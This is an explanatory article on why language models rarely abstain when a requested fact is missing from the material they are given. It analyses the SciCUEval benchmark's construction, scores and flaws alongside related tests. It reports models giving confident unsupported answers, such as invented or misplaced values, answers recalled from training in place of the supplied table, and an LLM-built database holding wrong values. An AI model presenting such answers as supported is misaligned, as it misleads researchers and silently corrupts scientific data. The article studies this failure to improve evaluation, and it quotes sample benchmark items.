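# Why language models abstain poorly when a scientific fact is missing from the material they are given

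## What does it mean for a fact to be absent, and what should a model then do?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Scientists use such models to extract facts from papers, tables and databases, but sometimes the fact they want is not there. Absence detection means recognising that a requested fact is not in the material supplied with the question. Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer because the support for one is missing or too weak.

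Suppose a chemist gives a model a small table of semiconductors and their band gaps (the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current, in electronvolts). The table lists silicon at 1.12, germanium at 0.67 and gallium arsenide at 1.42. The chemist has deleted the row for gallium nitride, but asks what band gap the table gives for it. The model might reply 2.1, a made-up figure. It might reply 3.4, which is about right but can only have come from training. Or it might reply that the table has no entry for gallium nitride. Only the last reply answers the chemist's question, which was about what the table gives.

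The context is any text, tables, database entries, images or data files supplied with a question. In this example, it is the table. Both numerical replies are false commitments, meaning substantive answers that the context does not support. Replying that the table has no entry for silicon would be the opposite mistake, a false abstention.

A remembered value is harder to fault than an invented one. The figure 3.4 serves a chemist who just wants the band gap of gallium nitride, but not one who wants to know what a particular laboratory measured on one set of samples, and neither can tell from the number alone which kind of value it is. In many settings the most useful reply would say that the row is missing and then give the textbook value, labelled as such. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) classify replies that decline and then guess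 anyway as partial abstention. A test that recognises only answers and abstentions has to count such replies as one or the other.

### Four places a fact can be missing

Researchers use "unanswerable" for several situations. A fact can be missing from the context, from the answer options, from the model's memory, or from human knowledge.

The deleted row is a fact missing from the context, which is the kind of absence that absence detection tests. *Sufficient Context* (2024) frames this as a question for a judge: "Is the context sufficient to infer the answer to the question?" The judge needs only the question and the documents, so what the model learned in training does not affect the judgment.

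Absence from the answer options arises only in multiple-choice tests. The table might be complete while none of the four listed values is correct. Or the row might be missing while 3.4 is among the options, so a model can pick it because it is true. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, noted that some older reading tests had a "none of the above" option, but judged those tests less suitable for training systems that serve real users, who rarely supply a list of options.

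*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives a clean example of a fact absent from memory. It pairs the question of who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. The model has no document to consult, so it can rely only on its training. Whether a fact is in memory doesn't determine whether it is in the context, so a model that learned nothing about gallium nitride can still read the value off a complete table.

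Some facts are missing from human knowledge, such as the measured band gap of a compound that nobody has made. For other questions, evidence exists but does not settle the matter. One question in PubmedQA, a biomedical dataset, asks whether rugby headgear prevents concussion, and the supplied abstract reports only that 62% of players and 33% of coaches thought it could. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, counted PubmedQA's "maybe" answers as unanswerable. They also counted general-interest questions that the question writers had altered so that the paragraph no longer answered them, and questions about research papers that did not contain the answer. Abstention rates on these datasets measure different things, so averaging them is a mistake.

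Experiments most often confuse absence from the context with absence from the model's memory. Wen, Howe and Wang point out that even an ideal model would still answer some questions after they removed the context, because it could answer them from memory. They told models to reply "Unanswerable" when not sure of the answer, and a model that has learned the band gap of gallium nitride has good reason to be sure. An instruction to use only the table rules out answering from memory, at least in principle.

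Current models remember a good deal of this material. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked 22 frontier models for the properties of molecules in 12 datasets, giving them only the name of the dataset, the property and a text string for the molecule's structure. They compared the replies with the published values digit by digit. A chemist can estimate a solubility roughly from the structure, but the third significant figure of a measured value usually lies within the noise of the measurement. A model that matches such digits more often than the spread of published values would allow is probably reproducing a number it has seen. This happened in 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset when the models were set to do a moderate amount of reasoning before answering, and in 47 at the lowest reasoning settings. Most of the cases were in five datasets. In one of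 these, a model's median error was 0.020 kilocalories per mole, although the dataset assumes an uncertainty of 0.6 for most of its entries. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model found the number in the material it was given.

Abstention also differs from refusing a harmful request, though the two can look alike. The survey by Wen and colleagues treats them together, using three scores between 0 and 1: *a* for how answerable the query is, *c* for the model's confidence in its response, and *h* for how well the query and response accord with human values. A system should abstain fully if any score is zero. This scheme is sensible for building a chatbot but too broad for studying missing facts, because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be withholding an answer it has, while one that reports a missing row has no answer to withhold. Itai and colleagues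 found that two small models had distinct representations for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests, with a part common to all three. None of their questions concerned a fact deleted from a supplied document, so we don't know whether the overlap extends to that case.

### Calibration and the decision to abstain

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. In symbols,

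P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

A model can meet this definition without ever abstaining. Suppose the chemist deletes a hundred rows, and the model supplies a value for each one with 10% confidence. If ten of the values are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it gave ninety wrong values and never abstained.

Confidence is an estimate and abstention is a decision, and a threshold has to connect them. The usual method, as Wen and colleagues describe it in their survey, is to estimate the confidence as accurately as possible and then have the model abstain whenever it falls below some chosen level. The right level depends on what mistakes cost. Say that a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*k*. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then gains on average

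*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer costs four times what a correct one earns, the model should answer only above 80%. If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to answer everything. An exam that takes no marks off for mistakes sets exactly this incentive, and good calibration does nothing to change it.

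Calibrated refusal means abstaining when, and only when, the chance of a supported correct answer is too low. A model may be rightly 99% confident that gallium nitride has a band gap of about 3.4 eV, even though the edited table does not support that figure. Ordinary calibration concerns whether the answer is true, so a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell what the table contains. The survey makes the related observation that whether a query is answerable at all is hard to express as model confidence.

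Researchers can measure calibration without allowing abstention. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), every model gave a number for a molecular property and a stated uncertainty. The study divided the molecules into those whose published values at least one model could reproduce from memory and those whose values none could. In all 42 sets of language-model results, the stated uncertainty was smaller for the remembered molecules, as it should be, but it shrank by less than the actual error did. These results describe the models' calibration but don't show what the models would do if they were free to give no number.

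### Why a wrong value costs more than a blank

In much of science the penalty *k* is high, because readers can see that a value is missing but not that it is wrong. Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, describes a database that a model filled by reading about 26,000 papers. One record listed bulk iron selenide with a transition temperature (below which a material loses all electrical resistance) of 109 kelvin, when the true figure is near 8. The 109 belonged to a single layer of the compound on a substrate, and the record was the highest in its family of materials. Another record listed iron selenide at 6.5 kelvin, based on a sentence reporting that the films were *not* superconducting down to that temperature.

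Lu's rule is to discard doubtful values, because discarding a real measurement loses one record, whereas accepting a wrong one "corrupts the database silently". Where a paper does not state a property, the field stays empty. Most papers do not report most properties, so an empty field is usually correct, and a model that tends to fill in blanks would have a great many chances to make errors.

Wrong values also do disproportionate damage. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built an artificial scientific literature in which they knew every error. When 15% of the records were wrong, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors. With 5% wrong, the share was still 39%. The largest errors are extreme values, which someone searching for the best material looks at first. The percentages depend on the mix of errors, but the mechanism is general.

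Manoj and colleagues found no confirmed case of a model inventing such a value outright in their own database of optical materials. Their main problem was real numbers under the wrong label. But a model can also fill a gap by misplacing a real number. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) reports that when a paper described some samples fully and others only in part, the model occasionally gave the partly described samples the properties of the fully described ones. The numbers were in the paper, but the paper did not report them for those samples.

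### How the test developed

Early reading tests for computers mostly guaranteed that the passage held the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most closely related to the question. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that some unanswerable questions got in, mainly through noise.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to break that habit in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, a new version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to stay on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question is about the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and soon after mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the plausible wrong answer.

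The best system at the time scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question. People scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers on unanswerable questions matched the tempting answer exactly. When software generated the unanswerable questions instead, the best score was at least 15 points higher, so much of the difficulty came from the near misses. Systems improved quickly, and one later system reached 83.

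Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, extended work on unanswerable questions to scientific papers. Their dataset, QASPER, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. The people who wrote the questions had seen only each paper's title and abstract, so they did not know which questions the rest of the paper would answer. The 10.2% of questions with no answer in the paper were therefore not written to be unanswerable.

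A model can have a high rejection rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, without seeing the paper. On the unanswerable questions, a model that read the full paper scored 26.21, a version that saw only the question scored 66.67, and people scored 69.44. The question-only version had little choice but to output "unanswerable" often, and it scored only 5.91 on questions whose answers other readers had copied from the text.

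By 2023 the setting had changed to chatbots that answer from documents fetched by a search engine. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RGB benchmark. One of its tests, "negative rejection", supplied only documents that were related to the question but lacked the answer. The questions were based on recent news to keep models from answering from memory, and the instructions specified the exact sentence to produce when the documents were insufficient. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, one model answered Germany, using figures for the 2018 games.

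In RGB, the best rejection rates among six models, now several generations old, were 45% in English and 43.33% in Chinese. These rates count any reply that ChatGPT judged to convey, in any wording, that the information was missing. When only the prescribed sentence counted, the best rates were 31% and 8.67%. Poor reading was not the main obstacle, at least for ChatGPT, which answered 96.33% of the English questions correctly when the documents contained no distractors. *SciCUEval* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the abilities RGB tests to scientific texts, tables and databases, many of which are public, so models may be able to answer from memory. It renamed negative rejection "information-absence detection".

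## How does SciCUEval test for missing facts, and how did models score?

SciCUEval contains 11,343 questions, each paired with scientific material. Yu and colleagues, mostly at Zhejiang University, took the material from papers and public databases in biology, chemistry, physics, biomedicine and materials science. They divided the questions into ten sub-datasets of roughly a thousand each. Two use text, four use tables and four use knowledge graphs.

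| Sub-dataset | Material | Form | All questions | Absence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatText | Materials science papers | Text | 940 | 146 |
| BioText | Biology papers and protocols | Text | 968 | 97 |
| MatTab | Materials Project (crystals) | Table | 936 | 150 |
| IaeaTab | International Atomic Energy Agency (nuclear data) | Table | 1,130 | 222 |
| ProtTab | PubChem (proteins) | Table | 1,252 | 249 |
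| MolTab | PubChem (molecules) | Table | 1,305 | 259 |
| GoKG | Gene Ontology (gene functions) | Graph | 1,180 | 254 |
| HipKG | HIPPIE (protein interactions) | Graph | 1,165 | 236 |
| PhaKG | PharmKG (drugs, genes, diseases) | Graph | 1,217 | 256 |
| PriKG | PrimeKG (diseases) | Graph | 1,250 | 205 |

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. For example, the triple [GDPD3, anatomy_protein_present, lymph node] records that the protein GDPD3 occurs in lymph nodes. One protein or disease can appear in many triples, so the triples form a network in which a researcher can trace a path from a drug to a gene to a disease. SciCUEval gave models the triples as a plain list.

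The questions test four abilities. The largest group, 4,104 questions, tests whether a model can find one fact among many irrelevant ones, which Yu and colleagues call relevant information identification. Another 3,011 require combining several entries, such as picking the isotope with the largest energy out of four, and 2,154 require an inference from the material. The remaining 2,074, or 18% of the total, test absence detection, which they define as abstaining when everything in the context is irrelevant or unreliable. But the questions they describe cover only irrelevance, and none includes an answer from a source the model should distrust.

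### How to make a fact go missing

Yu and colleagues built every absence question from an identification question. To make an identification question, they drew an entry from a source (a table row, a triple or a passage of text) and had a language model write a question and answer from it. For example, the model used the PubChem row for compound 13182 to write a question about the compound's InChIKey, a 27-character code that identifies a molecule.

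They then surrounded the entry with distractors. A program called Sentence-BERT converted every entry in the sub-dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. For tables and graphs, Yu and colleagues added the 200 to 300 entries most similar to the original one, and for text the five most similar passages. With the original entry still in place, the result is an identification question. To turn it into an absence question, they deleted the original entry, left the question and the distractors alone, and changed the expected answer to a fixed refusal.

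One published SciCUEval question is about the number of sites (atomic positions in the repeating unit of a crystal) in the material with ID mp-768851. The ID comes from the Materials Project, which its *Introduction* describes as a US Department of Energy effort to calculate the properties of materials in advance and publish them. The model receives a table with columns for ID, formula, number of sites, volume and density, but no row for mp-768851. The expected reply is "I cannot answer the question due to insufficient information in the retrieved data."

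A person with a search box could check whether the ID is in the table in a few seconds, with no expertise in crystals. The task is a fair test of a language model because the table contains many plausible wrong answers. All the IDs have the same format, and every row has a number in the sites column.

The near misses can be closer in the knowledge graphs. Another example asks how the genes "nbc 1" and "nbc 3" are related. One of the triples that Yu and colleagues show beside it links nbc 1 to acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body, rather than to nbc 3.

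SciCUEval's setting is harder in some respects than that of RGB, the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which supplied five documents per question. Unlike RGB's prompt, SciCUEval's does not tell models what to write if the material is insufficient.

### The scores

Yu and colleagues tested 18 models and measured absence detection by the rejection rate. The next table gives the results for the 14 general-purpose models. The other four, which had extra training on scientific material, also all scored below 20%.

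| Model | Developer | Rejection rate (%) | Identification accuracy (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 49.10 | 82.95 | 59.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 43.57 | 88.29 | 64.69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 25.42 | 71.38 | 51.16 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 19.51 | 89.72 | 61.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 14.71 | 77.81 | 54.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 11.75 | 94.13 | 69.72 |
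| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 9.02 | 69.92 | 46.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 7.16 | 77.61 | 53.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 6.87 | 81.05 | 49.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 6.05 | 90.80 | 57.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 5.88 | 75.34 | 45.50 |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral | 4.76 | 56.80 | 37.58 |
| GLM4-9B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | 2.53 | 71.48 | 46.46 |
| Gemma2-9B | Google | 2.38 | 66.97 | 42.20 |

Only three models abstained on more than 20% of the absence questions, and none on more than half. The 20% cutoff is arbitrary, and GPT-4o missed it by half a percentage point. At the bottom of the table, DeepSeek-V3 abstained on about 118 of the 2,074 questions and Gemma2-9B on about 48.

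Models that were better at finding facts were not reliably better at noticing that a fact was missing. One might expect them to be, because a model that can pick out the row for one material among 300 must somehow be comparing IDs, and should find no match when the row is gone. The two best models at identification, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, abstained on 11.75% and 6.05% of the absence questions. Across the 14 general models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Most of that correlation comes from the weaker models, several of which are poor at both tasks. Among the eight models that found more than 77% of the facts, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

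The Gene Ontology questions give the cleanest comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered 91.91% of the identification questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 91.72%, but their rejection rates were 82.28%, 11.02% and 1.57%, respectively.

A system can find the right fact when it is present without being able to tell when it is missing. For example, a program that always returned the value from the row closest to the one requested, however far away, would get every identification question right and every absence question wrong. Abstaining also requires deciding whether the closest row is close enough. The scores don't show whether language models work like this program, but they do show that a high identification score isn't evidence that a model will notice gaps.

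Model size is also a poor guide to how often a model abstains, although Yu and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between size and performance on the benchmark as a whole. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), abstained far more often than either DeepSeek model, each with 671 billion. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, abstained more than three times as often as Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion. The abstention rates of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 differed by only one percentage point.

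Reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, did somewhat better. DeepSeek-R1 had a rejection rate of 11.75%, about twice that of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size. Qwen3-8B, which Yu and colleagues ran with its reasoning switched on, came second of all 18 models at 43.57%. However, these are only two reasoning models, and the gap between their rates is much larger than the gap between the two DeepSeek models.

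Each model's rejection rate also varied between sub-datasets. Llama 4 Scout abstained on 73.33% of the absence questions about crystals but only 9.27% of those about molecules, although both sets use tables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejection rate was 82.28% on one knowledge graph and 28.29% on another. Most models almost never abstained on the two text sub-datasets. The overall rejection rate is a plain average of the ten sub-datasets, so the 97 questions in BioText count as much as the 259 in MolTab.

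Scout's result on the crystals also shows why a high rejection rate can mislead. Scout answered only 53.85% of the identification questions in the same sub-dataset correctly. Some of its errors may have been false abstentions, in which case it did well on the absence questions partly because it declined too readily. Yu and colleagues mark identification answers right or wrong and do not report how many of the wrong ones were refusals.

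The overall score doesn't reflect how well a model abstains, because fewer than one in five of the benchmark's questions test for missing facts. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest overall score even though it answered nearly nine in ten of the questions it should have declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at abstaining, ranks fourth overall.

### What the wrong answers look like

Yu and colleagues print in full one absence question that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. It asks for the PubMed numbers (identifiers of biomedical papers) of all articles on the interaction between two numbered entities, 25840 and 1528. The triple with the answer was missing, but the model replied with two article numbers. According to Yu and colleagues, it took them from the wrong entry. This is the same kind of error as the misplaced values in databases built by language models, though a single example doesn't show how common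 it is.

DeepSeek-R1 rarely reported that a fact was missing when it was, but in one example it made the opposite error. Asked which entity interacts with both epilepsy and diabetes mellitus, it answered that no entity in the data did. The correct answer was the drug gabapentin, which was in the data.

A model that answered with a correct value recalled from training would also fail this test. Yu and colleagues also asked the questions without any context, which gives a rough upper limit on how much the models could recall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.34% on the crystal questions without the table, compared with 73.71% with it. Even if all its correct answers without the table were to identification questions, R1 recalled only about a fifth of the facts that such questions ask for. Yet it answered 84% of the absence questions in that sub-dataset instead of abstaining. Unless R1 could recall many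 more of these facts than it gave without the table, most of those answers were wrong as well as unsupported.

On the text questions, however, GPT-4o scored 53.41% on BioText with no context, and DeepSeek-V3 did better on MatText without the papers (51.18%) than with them (45.31%). Many of these questions are multiple-choice, so a model can answer them by guessing or from general knowledge of the field. A model that picks the right option after the relevant paper has been removed may well be giving a true answer, but the remaining papers don't support it.

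### Overconfidence, and what to do about it

Yu and colleagues see the low scores as a sign of overconfidence. They think models tend to make up answers when uncertain and prioritize giving an answer over getting it right. They say Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B answer more conservatively and understand uncertainty better.

This may be correct, but the experiment did not measure confidence. A model that answers the question about mp-768851 might have misread another row as the right one and been confident because of that mistake. It might also have detected that the ID was missing and given a number anyway, or been unsure throughout and guessed. In all three cases, it would fail to abstain. The explanation for the better models has a similar gap, because a model can be conservative without understanding uncertainty. For example, a model that declined half of all questions at random would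 score 50% on this test, slightly above Claude.

Yu and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- estimating how uncertain a model is and rejecting answers below a set confidence
- training models to output calibrated probabilities
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training
- prompts that make the model verify its answer first

They tested none of these remedies on the benchmark. How well the confidence-based ones would work depends on which kind of failure produced the scores. A confidence threshold would catch guesses, but not answers from a model that has confidently read the wrong row, or from one that remembers the true value and is rightly sure of it. A verification step looks more promising for the tables, since a model that had to quote the row for mp-768851 before giving a number would have no row to quote, though it could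 still invent one.

### Did anyone check that the facts were missing?

An absence question is valid only if the answer is missing from the whole context, and deleting one entry does not guarantee that. Yu and colleagues chose the distractors because they resembled the deleted entry, which also makes them the entries most likely to repeat its content. A graph of protein interactions might list the same interaction again with the two names swapped, or a related paper might describe the same finding. If the fact is still in the context, a model that finds it is marked wrong for giving a supported answer.

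SciCUEval also describes the deletion incompletely. The published prompt for this step gives a language model the identification question, the entry that answers it and the full context, with an instruction to remove that entry. But the output format has fields only for the question and the answer, not for the edited context. A short script may have done the deleting, which would be easy and reliable for table rows.

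Quality control had two stages. In the first, a language model such as GPT-4o judged whether each answer was "explicitly extractable or logically deducible from the provided context", and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions that received a yes. As worded, this criterion does not fit absence questions, because the correct answer is a refusal, which the context does not state. A lenient judge might accept that the refusal follows logically from a table without the right row, but a strict one would have rejected all 2,074 questions. The judge may instead have seen the questions with their original answers, before the deletion. That would explain the wording, but it would leave the deletion unchecked. A suitable test would give the judge the edited context and the original answer, and keep the question only if the judge could not find support for that answer.

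Five researchers with doctoral-level training then reviewed the questions by hand. They checked whether each question tested the intended ability, whether it was clear and whether the context fully supported the answer. A careful reviewer could have caught a failed deletion, but the pace makes it doubtful that the review was careful. Yu and colleagues paid $30 per hundred questions, and the reviewers finished about 11,000 questions in one week. If each reviewer worked forty hours, they had about a minute per question, and confirming that a fact is missing means looking through 200 to 300 entries.

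The reviewers approved 90.83% of the questions, and Yu and colleagues write that they accepted only those. The payments suggest that the reviewers saw about 11,000 questions, so removing the other 9.17% would have left roughly 10,000, but the published set has 11,343. Either the reviewers saw considerably more than 11,000 questions, or about 1,040 rejected questions are still in the set.

If the rejected questions did stay in the benchmark, they would affect the rejection rates most if all of them were absence questions. That is very unlikely, but it would leave about 1,034 sound absence questions. If all 118 of DeepSeek-V3's abstentions fell among those, its rejection rate would rise from 6% to 11%. GPT-4o's would rise to about 39%, and Claude's could approach 100%. Faulty questions on this scale could therefore change the better models' results considerably, but the weakest would still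 score low. If the faults were spread evenly over the four abilities, no score would move by more than a few points. Both calculations assume that the reviewers caught most of the faults, which is not certain at a minute per question.

The results also have smaller problems. Qwen2.5-7B's four detailed ability scores on the two text sub-datasets match its scores on two of the knowledge graphs to two decimal places, which must be a copying error. The error seems not to have reached the main results, because the overall rejection rate of 9.02% works out only if the true text scores were near 1%. Yu and colleagues also marked a question wrong whenever the papers supplied with it were too long for the model, so a few of the failures on text may be questions the model never processed.

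### No newer scores

All 18 models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them several times. Yu and colleagues mentioned plans for a version covering more areas of science. As of December 2026, there appears to be no such version, no public repository for the dataset and no published run on 2026 models. Without the questions, outsiders can't check the deletions or update the scores.

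*SciEvalKit* (2025), a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and outside contributors, is a larger collection of more than 15 scientific benchmarks, but it does not include SciCUEval. It sorts its tests under seven abilities, including writing scientific code and proposing hypotheses, but recognising that a fact is missing is not one of them.

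## Can the wording and format of the test produce low scores?

SciCUEval's printed instructions leave a model little room to refuse. For text questions, Yu and colleagues list four options and tell the model, "Your answer only needs to include the one or more correct option labels". The instructions end, "You should give your answer directly without any other characters." One absence question in this format is about which feature of a mechanical material built from elliptical gears enables a certain transition. All five papers supplied with it are irrelevant, and the expected reply is a full sentence beginning "I cannot answer the question". A model that follows the instructions can't give that reply, because it may write only one or more of the letters A, B, C and D.

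The prompts for absence questions on tables and knowledge graphs offer no options, but they keep the ban on other characters. A model could still refuse by treating "not in the table" as its answer. However, none of the printed prompts mentions abstaining or the possibility that the fact is missing. The only hint is the opening request to answer "based on the content".

The models may have received prompts that differ from the ones SciCUEval prints. The refusal it expects is almost word for word the one that RGB's prompt gave models to use. SciCUEval may also have given models this wording and left it out of its printed examples. If so, the models ignored an explicit instruction, and their low scores are stronger evidence that they abstain poorly. One of the paper's case studies also fits the printed prompts badly. Asked how a vaccine relates to hepatitis B in a knowledge graph, Llama 4 Maverick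 replied "C", an option label, although the printed question has no options. Either the model received the instructions for multiple-choice questions or it produced a label for no good reason. The code isn't public, so nobody outside the team can check which prompts the models received.

### Scores on tables, graphs and text

If the label-only instruction suppresses refusals, rejection rates should be lowest on text, and for most models they are. GPT-4o abstained on 58.00% of the absence questions about the table of crystals, but on only one of the 243 about text (0.68% of those about materials science papers and 0.00% of those about biology papers).

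The next table shows the published rates for eight models, averaged separately over the four table sub-datasets, the four graph sub-datasets and the two text sub-datasets. The last column shows each model's overall rate without the text questions.

| Model | Tables (%) | Graphs (%) | Text (%) | Tables and graphs together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
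| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 32.5 | 17.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 21.7 | 0.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

Four other general-purpose models (both sizes of Llama 3.1, GLM4-9B and Gemma2-9B) stayed below 12% on all three forms. Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B are omitted here because their published text scores don't agree with their overall rates.

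Claude is the exception, abstaining on 54.11% of the materials text questions and 52.58% of the biology ones, about the same as on the graphs. If it received the printed prompt, it broke the formatting rule about 130 times by abstaining. A model that noticed the missing fact but followed the instruction to reply with labels only would score zero, so the rejection rate on these questions partly measures how a model resolves the conflict between that instruction and the one to use the content.

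But the label-only format can't explain most of the low scores. Text makes up two of the ten sub-datasets, and excluding it raises only one of the 14 general-purpose models, GPT-4o, above 20%. DeepSeek-V3's score rises from 6.05% to 7.3%.

Rates also vary widely when the printed prompt stays the same. On tables alone, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 9.27% on molecules to 58.00% on crystals, and Claude's from 23.29% on nuclear data to 58.59% on molecules. Something other than the wording must account for these differences.

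The text questions also differ in difficulty, not just in their label-only instruction. Checking that five papers do not support any of four statements is harder than checking that an ID is missing from a column. Isolating the effect of the format would require running the same text questions again with a fifth option such as "the papers do not say", which nobody seems to have done.

### Answers from memory

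A model may also answer because it doesn't need the context. Without any context, GPT-4o got more than half of the biology text questions right but scored only 14.64% on the crystal questions. Both scores cover all question types. About half of the crystal questions ask the model to choose among four candidates, so blind guessing would score up to about 13% overall, and there is little sign that GPT-4o remembered the table. Guessing would score at most about 22% on the biology questions, so most of GPT-4o's score there came from something other than guessing.

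A model that answers correctly after the source paper is removed need not have remembered the paper. One of SciCUEval's identification questions, the kind that Yu and colleagues turned into absence questions, asks for the main objective of the statistical framework in a paper called "Augmented Doubly Robust Post-Imputation Inference for Proteomic Data". The correct option is the one about valid inference for proteomic data with missing values. A reader who knows that imputation means filling in missing values can choose it from the title alone, and the title would still be in the question if the paper were deleted from the context.

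This weakens the text questions as a test of absence detection, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o almost never abstained on them. A model that gets 53% right without the papers still gets nearly half wrong, so on many of the absence questions GPT-4o probably gave a label when it had neither the right paper nor the right answer.

Memory may matter on the tables and graphs too. GPT-4o tended to have lower rejection rates on the sub-datasets where it scored higher without context, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 across the eight sub-datasets. It abstained least on molecules and Gene Ontology, its two best without context. Claude shows no such pattern, and its highest rejection rate was on Gene Ontology, which was also its best table or graph sub-dataset without context. Perhaps GPT-4o answered from general knowledge where it could, while Claude kept to the supplied triples. However, eight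 sub-datasets are few, and the scores without context mix question types that are easier or harder to guess.

Yu and colleagues know the value they deleted for each absence question, so they could easily count how many of the unsupported answers match it, but they don't report this count. A high share of matches would suggest that the models answered from memory, while a low share would suggest that they misread rows or invented answers.

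### What happens when models have a way to decline

Several experiments include a way of declining among the answer options, which removes the conflict in SciCUEval's text prompt. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest of these in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice. They asked six models to reason step by step and compared the models' accuracy on the original and altered versions.

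| Model | Correct on original (of 68) | Correct on altered version (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Every model did worse on the altered questions, which Bedi and colleagues take as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case. Three of the models were also tested on SciCUEval, and that comparison is more useful here. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on none of SciCUEval's text absence questions but chose "None of the other answers" on 84% of the altered questions. GPT-4o rose from 0.3% to 49%, and Claude, which had broken SciCUEval's format, rose only from 53% to 62%. This is what one would expect if the label-only format had suppressed refusals in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

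The comparison is loose because the tests differ in more than format. The medical questions came with no documents, so the models had to judge each option from what they knew. Saying that all the options are wrong is also different from saying that a paper is missing. And listing an option that rejects all the others reminds the model that there may be no good answer.

Only 68 of the 100 altered questions made the final set after the clinician's check, which suggests that removing the intended answer often left another acceptable one. This problem could also affect SciCUEval. It is probably much less common in SciCUEval's table questions, because table rows overlap less than medical options do. But its text questions are also multiple-choice, and nobody has published a comparable check of them.

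Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2024) test a similar option over a wider range of subjects in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* Their dataset, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so declining is the right choice. They wrote 900 new questions on Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, because they expected training data to contain little about it. The rest come from general-knowledge and exam datasets.

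The option to decline had little effect on some models by itself. On the unanswerable music questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 0.6% of the time, Mistral 7B 3.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the six models tested, 32.8%. A fair test must give models a way to decline, but they don't reliably use it.

The form of a question can matter even when it comes without a list of options. Wen, Howe and Wang found that many models seemed unable to abstain on yes-or-no questions under standard prompts. A yes-or-no question limits the reply much as a demand for a label does.

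### What happens when the prompt tells models to abstain

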